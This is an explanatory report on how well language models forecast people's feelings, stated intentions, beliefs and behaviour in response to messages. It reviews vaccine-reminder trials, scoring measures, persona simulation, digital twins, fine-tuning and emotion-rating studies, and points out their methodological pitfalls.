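# How accurately language models predict how people will react to a message

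## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is scored

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Since 2022 researchers, and later companies, have used these models to forecast how people will react to a message, such as an advertisement, a health reminder, a campaign leaflet or a survey question, before anyone sends it. In this report, a reaction is whatever a person feels, says, believes or does after receiving the message. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so it matters which one a study measured.

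### One text message, four reactions

In February 2021 UCLA Health, a large Californian health system, texted patients who had just become eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine. One version told them that "a COVID-19 vaccine has just been made available to you" and urged them to "claim your dose". A plainer version said they could get the vaccine and gave the same booking link. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports what the patients did, and how people who saw the texts online answered questions.

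A prediction can be about how a message makes people feel. Online readers rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly the message made them feel that the vaccine was already theirs, and the "claim your dose" wording raised that rating by almost 0.4 points. A second type of prediction is about how people answer questions about the message, such as how persuasive it is or how likely they would be to book. The researchers found no evidence that the wording raised people's stated intentions. A third is about changes in belief, for instance about how well the vaccine works or how much to trust it. Some versions of the text linked to a two-minute video meant to correct misconceptions of that kind. A fourth is about behavior. Among patients whose reminder lacked the "claim" wording, 17.01% got a first dose at UCLA Health within four weeks, and the wording added 1.09 percentage points.

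The video, by contrast, slightly raised people's stated interest online but had no detectable effect on vaccinations. This may be because the online participants had to watch it, while fewer than 21% of the patients chose to. Even a perfect forecast of the online answers would have led someone to choose the video and drop the wording that raised vaccinations.

Much the same team saw this again with booster shots in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which analysed three trials with 314,824 patients. Online, messages that explained the booster or praised people for their earlier doses scored 0.3 to 0.9 points higher for persuasiveness than a bare reminder, on a seven-point scale, and raised intentions to get the booster by about 0.4 points. In the field, they did no detectably better than the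 reminder. Human forecasters also did badly when asked to pick the best of three other messages. 85% of 40 experts and 93% of laypeople chose one of the two that offered a flu shot alongside the booster, but taken together those two did no better than the third, simpler message.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the trial behind *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, one set of arguments raised intentions by 2.7 points and vaccinations by 1.3 points. The second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is also compatible with a real effect half the size of the change in intentions. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) is serious evidence on the other side. It drew on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found their relative effectiveness "strikingly similar" across attitudes, intentions and behaviour.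 Both findings can hold, because intentions may be a fair guide to which kind of message works better on average but a poor guide to which of several sensible reminders works best when they differ by a point or less.

### Level and effect

Of the patients who got no text, 13.89% had a first dose at UCLA Health within four weeks, and that percentage is a level. Getting a text raised it by 3.57 points. That increase is a treatment effect, the average difference a message makes. So about 17.5% of the texted patients got the vaccine there, and roughly four in five of those would have done so anyway.

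The distinction matters because levels are often easier to predict than effects. If a forecaster had predicted 15.7% for both groups, each prediction would have been less than two points off, but the predicted effect of the text would have been zero.

For a single person i, the effect is the difference between two outcomes:

effectᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Yᵢ(1) is what the person does after seeing the message, and Yᵢ(0) is what the same person would have done without it. Nobody ever observes both. What researchers can do is assign a large number of people at random to see the message or not, and subtract one group's average from the other's:

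average effect = (mean of Y among people who saw it) − (mean of Y among people who did not)

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. Without it, people who saw a message tend to differ from people who did not, because a person or a system chose who would see it. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) measured the resulting error using 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook. For purchases and similar outcomes, the true median lift, meaning the relative increase the ads caused, was 5%. The better of two statistical methods that ignored the random control group and instead adjusted for differences between users gave an estimate of 24%. For early steps such as viewing a page, the figures were 29% and 83%. The estimates were too high even though the researchers had over 5,000 facts about each user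 to adjust with.

Asking people how a message changed them does not solve the problem either. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) told Americans about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, and 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other respondents read his profile with or without the accusation, at random. The accusation changed Democrats' ratings of him by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale and Republicans' by −2.01. Democrats had apparently used the direct question to report that they disliked Cornish, which they already did before hearing of any accusation.

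The groups in the Cornish example were small, but the pattern extended beyond that example. According to the *Errata* to the article, self-reported change had the opposite sign to the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons. A model that accurately imitated people's direct answers would reproduce their errors.

### An average, a spread, or one person

Suppose 100 people rate a message from 1 to 7, and 50 give it a 1 and 50 give it a 7. The average is 4. Now suppose 100 simulated respondents, which are copies of a language model that each answer as a described person, all give it a 4. Their average is exactly right, but the spread and the prediction for each person are wrong. The standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) is 3 among the real people and 0 among the simulated ones. A second simulation might get both the average and the spread exactly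 right by producing fifty 1s and fifty 7s, but still be useless for predicting individuals because it assigns every rating to the wrong person.

What counts as success depends on how the prediction will be used. A health system choosing one text for everybody needs to know the average effect. Someone worried that a message will upset a minority needs to know how much reactions vary, and probably who is in that minority.

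### Order and size

Two measures do most of the work in this literature. Write pᵢ for the prediction about item i, tᵢ for the true value, and a bar for an average over all n items. The items may be messages, questions or people. The correlation is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

In words: for each item, take how far the prediction lies above or below the average prediction, multiply by how far the truth lies above or below the average truth, and add up the products. The denominator then scales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. A variant, the rank correlation, does the same with the items' places in the ranking instead of their values. The mean absolute error is simpler:

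MAE = (1/n) Σ|pᵢ − tᵢ|

This is the average distance between prediction and truth, in the units of the outcome.

In this example, four messages have true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The last two columns show a baseline that predicts 2.5 for every message.

| Message | True effect | Model | Model's miss | Flat guess | Flat guess's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
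| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The numerator of the correlation formula is 4.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 4.5 = 10 and the denominator is √(20 × 5) = 10, so r = 1, the highest possible correlation. But every predicted effect is twice the actual effect, and the average error is 2.5 points. The flat guess has a much smaller average error, even though it contains no information about which message is best and its correlation is undefined. The doubling is harmless if the only decision is which message to send. But if the rule is to send every message that gains more than 3 points, the model's predictions would lead to sending three messages when only one meets the threshold.

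Human experts' forecasts can also correlate strongly with real effects yet err consistently in one direction. *Can large language models help predict results* describes 119 researchers who forecast the effects in a large study of how people judge displays of anger. Their forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.87, but they systematically overestimated the amount of bias against women.

### What a score has to beat

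Suppose a message goes to 100 people, and 10 of them find it offensive. A model predicts each person's reaction. It flags 14 people as offended and is right about 6 of them, so it gets 88 of the 100 predictions right. Answering "not offended" every time would get 90 right. A simple method used for comparison is called a baseline, and always guessing the most common answer is the simplest. But the model finds six of the ten offended people, and this baseline finds none. Which is better depends on how harmful it is to miss an offended person compared with raising a false alarm, and the percentage correct doesn't measure that.

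Forecasts stated as probabilities need a separate score, such as the Brier score. It averages (qᵢ − oᵢ)², where qᵢ is the predicted probability that person i takes offence and oᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. Lower scores are better. In this example, predicting a 10% chance for everyone scores 0.09, and predicting 0% for everyone scores 0.10. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probabilities they believe. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses a proper rule to compare models' forecasts of individual answers with forecasts based only on how often other respondents gave each answer.

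Language models have sometimes failed to beat simple baselines. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to predict people's survey answers from their demographic details. The baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same details. On American attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On a survey of values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) concludes more generally that a leaderboard comparing only language models can hide that they all do worse than a method that doesn't use one.

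A lookup table needs real answers to the same question, and nobody has those for a new message. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) therefore used baselines built from the previous year's questions. The model's ranking of the new questions by average answer correlated with the true ranking at 0.71, against 0.22 and 0.19 for the baselines. For the variance of the answers, a measure of their spread, the better baseline scored 0.43 and the model 0.31. Each simulated respondent's profile already included the previous year's answer to one of the questions, whether they had had their windows open in the past day. All of them repeated that answer, giving an average of 0.36, but the real average had risen to 0.62.

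People, then, do not always repeat themselves, and this limits how well anyone can predict them. Test-retest agreement is the share of people who give the same answer when asked again:

agreement = (number giving the same answer both times) / (number asked twice)

If 80% of people repeat their answer when asked again and a model gets 68% right, some researchers divide 68 by 80 and report 0.85. For answers on a scale, others use the correlation between people's first and second answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses this correlation, with data from Americans who answered the same survey two years apart. Some people will have changed their minds in two years, so the correlation depends partly on the length of the interval.

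A predictor can score higher than test-retest agreement, so that agreement is not a strict ceiling on accuracy. If someone answers "yes" with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, two of their answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a predictor that always guesses "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Test-retest agreement is still a practical benchmark, but a score close to it should be reported alongside a baseline.

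### Where the practice came from

The idea of a simulated sample goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023). They turned the race, age, party, ideology and other traits of real participants in American election surveys into short first-person backstories, then had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, complete a sentence about how each person had voted. They called the result a "silicon sample". Over the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, the correlation between simulated and reported votes rose from 0.90 to 0.92 to 0.94, but the gap between the simulated and real Republican shares also grew, from 1.3 points to 4.5 to 6.0. The match was poor for independents who leaned toward neither party. In 2020, their simulated votes agreed with their real ones 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual.

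In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) recalls scoffing when he first heard, in 2024, of using language models to simulate people. Two years later, he counted several startups and hundreds of papers on it. He grants that language models are excellent at prediction but remains unconvinced that the simulated people measure anything. He uses "forecast" to mean a prediction of an outcome that will happen and can be counted, such as ballots. "The percentage who would vote for X today" is much less concrete, and a simulated figure for it can only be checked against another survey.

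## How a model is made to predict a reaction

A language model takes in text and returns probabilities for what text comes next. To get a predicted reaction from it, researchers have to decide what to put in the prompt and how to turn the output into a number. They mostly do this in five ways, some of which can be combined.

### Asking for the average

The simplest method is to ask the model for a forecast. The prompt contains the message, a description of the audience and a question such as "What percentage of Americans over 50 would book a flu shot within a month of getting this text?" The percentage the model returns is the prediction. To predict a treatment effect, the researcher describes the group that gets the message and the group that doesn't, and asks the model for the difference in their responses. In the study of displays of anger described earlier, GPT-4's forecasts correlated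 with the real effects at 0.89, about as well as the experts' did, while those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, correlated at 0.07.

A variant tells the model to answer as a typical person. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) uses two such prompts as baselines, one for a typical human and one for a typical inhabitant of a given country. Its main method reads the probability the model gives to each answer option instead of having the model write an answer. If options 1 to 5 get 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the predicted average is 3, and the probabilities also show how much answers are expected to vary, which a written "3" would not.

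### Simulating a crowd, with and without the message

The second method asks for many individual answers and does the averaging afterwards. Each answer comes from a persona prompt, a short description of a person that the model has to answer as. Here is an invented one, in the style of the prompts that Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, gave their models:

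> You are a survey respondent with the following profile. Age: 58. Sex: female. Education: high school. Party: independent. This morning you got a text from your clinic: "Your flu shot is waiting for you. Reply YES to book." How likely are you to get a flu shot in the next month? Answer only with a whole number from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

A second version leaves out the sentence about the text from the clinic. The researcher runs both versions for several hundred profiles chosen to match the population, and subtracts. In the notation of *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), slightly simplified, g is the model's answer and xᵢ is the profile of simulated respondent i:

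effectᵢ = g(message; xᵢ) − g(no message; xᵢ)

average effect = (1/N) Σ effectᵢ

If the 58-year-old goes from 4 to 5, a second respondent stays at 6 and a third stays at 2, the average effect is a third of a point. With simulated respondents, unlike with real people, the researcher sees both outcomes for the same respondent, and *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* counts this among the method's biggest advantages. It is an advantage only if the model's answers shift for the same messages, and by the same amounts, as people's do. Simulating 10,000 respondents instead of 500 makes the average steadier but adds no new information about people.

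*Large language models can predict results* applies this method to an archive of 70 survey experiments, simulating a representative sample of Americans and comparing the answers across conditions. Anyone can try the method in a demo on Stanford's *AI Forecasting* page. To save money, the demo runs on GPT-4o-mini rather than GPT-4, which the paper used.

Small choices of wording in the prompt can also distort predictions. The prompts in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) end with the instruction to "predict the most likely answer for this respondent". Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile would book a flu shot without receiving a message, and 70% would book after receiving one. The most likely answer is "yes" in both cases, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would predict that 100% would book either way and that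 the message has no effect.

Even without such an instruction, simulated answers tend to bunch together, a pattern researchers call variance compression. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) counted how many answer options people and models effectively used in four datasets. The models used fewer options than people did on 75% to 99% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

### Copying one real person

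A digital twin is a simulated respondent whose prompt contains one real person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript, rather than just four or five facts. The model predicts that person's answer, and the researcher can check the prediction against the answer the person really gave. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. They built each twin from a person's background and answers from before 2023, then had it answer questions that the same person answered later.

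A researcher can paste years of a person's answers into the prompt, which makes it very long, or condense them into a written portrait. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) tried both, and with either one the model predicted people's remaining answers significantly better than a model that had no information about the person. A third option is retrieval, in which a program searches the person's record for whatever is relevant to the new question and puts only that in the prompt. Jia and Sharma got their clearest gains this way, though their twins were still limited at predicting individuals.

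The description used to build a twin also has to leave out the answers to be predicted. The personas in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) each describe one real respondent through 31 attributes: country, nine facts about the person's life, and 21 personal values. These attributes don't include the questions to be predicted. The researchers also didn't let the model write the descriptions, because it would have added coherence of its own, which would have accounted for some of the predictability they measured.

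To predict the effect of a message, the researcher runs each twin with and without it and subtracts, as with any other simulated respondent.

### Training on past answers

Unlike the three methods so far, fine-tuning changes the model, by training it further on real people's answers. Kolluri and colleagues built the largest collection of experiments for this purpose, SocSci210. It holds 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all from an American programme that runs social scientists' survey experiments on nationally representative samples. An AI agent wrote code to convert each study's files to a standard form, and succeeded with 210 of 321 studies.

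Each training example consists of a participant's profile, the text the participant saw, the question, and the answer the participant gave. The model reads everything but the answer and assigns a probability to each possible reply. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log(probability given to the real answer)

averaged over all the examples. If the model gave the real answer a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3, and at 50% it is 0.7. Over millions of examples, the cheapest way for the model to lower the loss is to give each answer about the probability with which people of that description choose it. After training, the researcher uses the model with ordinary persona prompts.

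Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 of the studies and tested on the other 40. Their main score compares the predicted and real distributions of answers to each question in each condition. It converts every scale to a range from 0 to 1 and measures how far, on average, the predicted answers would have to move to match the real distribution. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-14B, which produced their best model, reduced this distance from 0.205 to 0.151, or by 26%. On a seven-point scale, that is a drop from about 1.2 points to 0.9. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the gain as 36%, but the distances in the revised paper work out to 26%.

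Before training, the model did no better than ignoring the question and spreading the predicted answers evenly over the scale, which scores 0.203 (lower is better). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.174 without any special training. Random resamples of the human answers differed from the full set by 0.125, which the researchers treat as the best attainable score.

The predicted distributions improved, but predictions for individuals got worse. The accuracy score, which is 100 minus the average miss as a percentage of the scale, fell from 72.9 to 69.5. Kolluri and colleagues explain this with an example of ten men of the same age who see the same text. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. Always predicting 1 describes the group badly, but misses by only 0.8 on average. Predicting 0, 1 and 2 at random in the right proportions describes the group perfectly, yet the average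 miss rises to 0.92. A second kind of training, which taught the model to prefer a person's real answer to one given by someone with a different profile, raised individual accuracy to 74.0 but improved the distributions less. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore has to decide first whether predictions for individuals or for the group matter more.

The 26% is also a gain in predicting levels, not treatment effects. The same caution applies to the paper's most striking figure, a 71% fall in distance when a smaller model trained on three quarters of the conditions in a set of studies and predicted the remaining quarter. The paper doesn't compare this result with the obvious baseline of copying the answers from the study's other conditions. That baseline would probably do well too, because most messages change answers only a little. The 71% may therefore overstate how much the model would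 help an organisation that has already tested a dozen messages with one question and wants to predict the thirteenth.

SocSci210 contains survey answers from Americans, so predicting what people in other countries do is a harder test. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on two trials, in rural Ghana and in Sweden, that had encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Released and corpus-tuned models missed the vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and the treatment effects they predicted varied erratically in sign and size.

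### Turning a written reaction into a rating

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* that asking a model for a number makes its predictions less accurate. They had data from 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. Most people answered 4 or 5. When GPT-4o answered as people with the same characteristics, it mostly chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5.

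One method has the model write a sentence or two instead of choosing a rating, then converts the text into ratings. A separate program turns the model's text and five reference statements into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each reference statement stands for one rating, from a purchase being unlikely to its being likely. The method then calculates the cosine similarity between the text's list and each statement's list, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and scales the results to add up to 100%.

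Suppose a simulated shopper writes "I'd probably try it if it isn't too expensive", and the similarities come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Rating | Similarity to its statement | Minus the lowest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 30% |

The average rating is 3.9. The subtraction is necessary because the embeddings of "very likely" and "very unlikely" statements are close together. Without it, the five shares in this example would all lie between 17% and 23%. The subtraction also always gives one rating a share of zero for any one set of reference statements. Maier and colleagues averaged the results over six sets, which they wrote to cover the ways a shopper might express an intention to buy.

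The distributions became much more realistic. GPT-4o's similarity to the human answers rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88, on a measure that equals 1 when two distributions are identical.

The paper's main result is that the method "achieves 90% of human test–retest reliability", a figure that compares two correlations. The researchers correlated the 57 products' average ratings from simulated shoppers with those from real ones, and got 0.72. They then split each survey's participants at random into two halves, correlated the two halves' average ratings, and repeated this 2,000 times. Dividing the simulated panel's correlation by the human one gave 90%, which implies that the human correlation was roughly 0.8. The 90% is not the share of simulated answers that were right, and nobody took the survey twice. The human correlation is not quite the maximum the researchers call it, because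 both human halves contain sampling noise. A simulated panel that predicted every product's true average perfectly would score about 112%.

Direct ratings already scored about 80% on this measure, so the conversion improved the distribution of answers much more than the ranking of products. In those tests, the model saw a picture of the product concept. When GPT-4o saw only the text, direct ratings scored 90% and the conversion 83%. The text-only comparison is more relevant to ranking written messages, and it favours asking the model directly for a number.

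A model can also produce realistic distributions when its answers barely depend on the product. Without any personal details in the prompt, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the human distributions even better than before, at 0.91, because it rated almost everything as highly as people did. But its score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%.

Maier and colleagues compared their method with a conventional machine-learning program trained on half of the surveys and tested on the rest. The program reached 65%, against 88% for their method on the same test. But its inputs were only the shopper's demographics and the product's category, price tier and source, without the description given to the language model. The researchers also tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, and they say it is unclear how well those statements would work on other surveys.

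The products were hypothetical, so the study measured no purchases. It predicts what people say they would buy, which can differ from what they do, as the vaccination trials showed. All nine authors worked for PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, or Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products. Both companies have a commercial interest in simulated consumers working.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026), an independent test, was less favourable to the similarity method. It compared the method with having a language model rate the written answers. The language models were more accurate, at 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o. Vera Pichardo concludes that the benefit of the similarity method is that the same kind of model doesn't both write and grade the text.

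### The same facts in a different order

Most of these methods require someone to write a description of a person and put the facts in some order. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft paper by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), tested whether that order matters. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 30 policy questions as each of 200 participants from a large American political survey. They did this 100 times, each time shuffling only the order of the demographic and ideological facts.

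For every question, estimated support differed by at least 6 percentage points between the lowest and highest runs. For 13 of the 30 questions, it differed by 10 points or more. The largest difference was on allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, where estimated support ranged from 21% to 41%.

Those are the extremes of 100 runs. The standard deviation was between 1 and 4 points depending on the question, and typically about 2. Some of this variation may not be due to the order. If a model's answers are partly random, they will vary a little even when the prompt stays the same. Repeating one fixed order many times would show by how much. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

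Someone who runs one prompt once gets one of those 100 numbers and has no way to tell which. This hardly matters if the aim is to learn whether support is nearer 30% or 70%, but it does matter when choosing between two similar messages. The "claim your dose" wording raised vaccinations by about 1 point. Suppose a model is otherwise perfect but its estimates vary by 2 points. If it were run once for each wording, with the facts in a different order, it would pick the worse wording about one time in three. Keeping the order the same for both wordings should help if the order shifts both estimates in the same way, but Shor and colleagues tested policy questions, not messages, so their data cannot confirm this.

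A better remedy is to vary the order deliberately and average the results. If single runs typically vary by 2 points, the average of 100 independent runs varies by only 0.2. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) randomly assigns each simulated respondent one of three instruction formats and one of three persona formats, and also shuffles the attributes and the questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* always puts the 21 personal values last, right before the question, and warns that this may have influenced its results. Averaging cannot remove an error that every version of the prompt shares. In the draft by Shor and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates missed the real level of support by about 10 points on average, several times the typical variation.

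The order of the facts is only one of many choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model and its settings, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the questions came all at once, in groups or one at a time. The set-ups that ranked people well were often poor at reproducing the spread of answers or the relationship between two attitudes. Cummins then reran a published analysis by Argyle and colleagues, who originated the silicon sample, with 66 other defensible set-ups. The correlation between the patterns in the simulated and the human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Someone who tries several set-ups and reports only one can therefore make the method look excellent or useless, perhaps without meaning to. Fixing the set-up before seeing any results prevents this, but finding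 out which set-up is right requires some human answers to compare with.

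## Predicting what people will feel

When models predict feelings, it is not obvious whose answers the predictions should match. Suppose a manager texts the staff, "Sadly, we have to cancel Friday's party." The text expresses regret, but the manager, who hates parties, is relieved. Most of the staff are mildly disappointed, but one who couldn't find a babysitter is delighted. A prediction could be right about any one of these four feelings and wrong about the others.

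### Four emotions, one message

| Target | In the example | Who can supply the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion the text expresses | Regret | The author, asked what the text was meant to express |
| The emotion the author felt | Relief | The author |
| The average reader's emotion | Mild disappointment | A sample of readers, asked how they feel |
| One reader's emotion | Delight | That reader |

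Only the last two are reactions to the message. Sentiment analysis, the older practice of having a program label text as positive or negative, is usually meant to identify the first. Many datasets instead contain strangers' guesses about what the author felt.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, tested how good such guesses are. They collected 7,200 social media posts, each with text and an image, from the 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland who wrote them. For each post, the writer reported the emotion they had felt during the event behind it and the emotion they had expressed in it. The main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed in about one post in ten. Three other people then read each of 1,440 posts and tried to guess the writer's answers.

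The score for this task is F1, which combines two ways of being right. For anger, precision is the share of posts labelled angry that really were angry, and recall is the share of the angry posts that got the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 100 posts express anger. A reader labels 30 posts as angry and is right about 12 of them. Precision is 12/30 = 0.40, recall is 12/20 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.48. A perfect score is 1.

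Bagdon and colleagues averaged F1 scores across six emotions. The majority vote of the three readers scored 0.48 at identifying the emotion the author had expressed, and the best model scored 0.51, a difference that was not statistically significant. That model was a fine-tuned version of CLIP, an older program that links images with text. The only language model tested, the small Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0.49.

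Readers agreed with one another (0.57) more than with the author (0.47 for a single reader), so they often misread a post in the same way. Some of the errors arose because authors left information out of their posts. CLIP's score rose to 0.60 when the researchers trained it on the authors' own descriptions of what had happened instead of on the posts. Scores fell by more than 0.2 for both readers and models on posts where the author had felt one thing and expressed another.

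Language models did somewhat better than people at identifying writers' emotions in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025). In the study, 123 Americans labelled 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Five language models averaged an F1 of 0.40. People of the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed from the author on at least two of these scored 0.28. These scores are not comparable with those of Bagdon and colleagues, because guessing is harder with 28 options than with six. In both studies, though, a model recovered an author's emotion at least as well as a stranger did, although neither did well.

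Identifying the author's emotion would not show how readers feel anyway. In *Persona-E2*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 36 university-educated people aged 18 to 25 read 3,111 short texts from the news, social media and accounts of everyday life, and say how each one made them feel. A separate program classified the emotion in each text. Readers reacted mostly negatively to 59% of the social media posts it classified as positive, and mostly positively to 43% of the everyday accounts it classified as negative. Some of this gap may come from the program's mistakes, since nobody asked the original writers what they felt, and from the researchers' decision to count surprise as positive. Even so, a draft's sentiment score seems a poor guide to how readers will react.

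### Matching the average reader

Researchers often describe feelings with two numbers instead of a list of emotions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how calm or stirred up the person is. Contentment and excitement both have high valence, but excitement has much higher arousal. Gloom and panic are both unpleasant, but panic has much higher arousal.

Language models predict people's average ratings of emotion very well. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, gave five models words and images that large groups of people had already rated. The models answered the same kind of question as people had, such as how strongly the word "respectful" relates to happiness on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model rated everything 20 times, and the researchers compared its average ratings with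 people's. For words, GPT-4o's averages correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The correlation was 0.90 for valence (how pleasant a word is) but 0.79 for arousal (how calming or exciting it is). Across the whole study, correlations for arousal ranged from 0.59 to 0.81.

These figures are impressive, but the human ratings had been public for years, so the models' training data may have included some of them. Single words and pictures are also much simpler than a message from somebody the reader knows. In every comparison, a model's 20 runs differed from one another less than people did. Making the models answer more randomly may not fix this. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared models with people from different cultures, more randomness made the models' answers slightly more varied but no closer to human answers.

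*LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts and newer models. In classes at a Beijing university, 81 adults read literary excerpts in Chinese, most of them translations, each split into seven short segments. After each segment they rated their own valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they felt) from 1 to 9. Each of the 39 excerpts had about 11 readers. Three models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave ratings at the same points without seeing later segments.

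For each excerpt, the researchers correlated the model's seven ratings with the readers' seven averages. The table gives the median correlation for GPT-5.6-sol. It also shows how well one reader's ratings matched the other readers' average, and how two simple baselines did. One baseline uses only the average ratings at the same segment position (1 to 7) in the other 38 excerpts. The other looks up the emotional ratings of the words in each segment.

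| Correlation with readers' averages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.725 | 0.607 | 0.618 |
| One reader, against the other readers | 0.516 | 0.274 | 0.330 |
| Position only | 0.167 | 0.470 | 0.268 |
| Word ratings only | 0.259 | 0.252 | – |

The position baseline matters most for arousal, because excerpts tend to become more stirring as they go on. Predictions based on position alone, without any of the text, reach 0.470, so the model's 0.607 is a smaller improvement than it first seems. For valence, the baselines do badly, and the model's predictions clearly depend on the text. When readers' valence moved by at least half a point against the usual pattern for that position, the three models got the direction right 69% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

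GPT-5.6-sol was less accurate at predicting the size of the ratings. On average, it rated the excerpts 0.7 points less pleasant than readers did, and its valence ratings were typically off by 1.3 points. A baseline combining position and word ratings was off by 0.7, and a single reader typically came within 1.0 of the other readers' average. So the model was better than one reader at predicting when the average would rise or fall, but worse at predicting how pleasant people would find the text.

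### From the average reader to one reader

GPT-5.6-sol followed the average more closely than a typical reader did on 69% of the excerpts for valence and 82% for arousal. Su and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman reading, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose each rating has two parts:

rating = part all readers share + personal part

Suppose also that the two parts are unrelated and vary by the same amount. The personal parts largely cancel out in an average over many readers, so a model that predicts the shared part perfectly will correlate with the average at almost 1, even if it has no information about who will react differently. But the shared part accounts for only half the variance of any one person's ratings, so the same model will correlate with that person's ratings at √0.5, or about 0.71. One reader's ratings will also correlate with everyone else's average at about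 0.71, because the personal part of that reader's ratings is unrelated to the average.

More generally, a predictor that knows only the text cannot expect a correlation with individual ratings above

√(share of the variance that the text explains)

For *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) asked 291 people in the UK to rate how Facebook posts from major news outlets made them feel, with each person rating about 50 posts. Differences between posts explained 13.1% of the variance in arousal, or how stirred people felt. Predictions that exactly matched the average reader's arousal for each post would therefore correlate with individual ratings at about √0.131, or 0.36.

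Adding 47 facts about the readers, including their age, politics, personality and trust in the media, raised the explained share to 28.6%. Giving each reader a personal average, whatever the reason for it, raised it to 31.7%. The other two thirds came from how a particular reader responded to a particular post, or from noise such as careless answers. Readers agreed much more about valence (0.47) than about arousal (0.15), on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Predicting whether a reader will find a post pleasant should therefore be easier than predicting how stirred up they will be.

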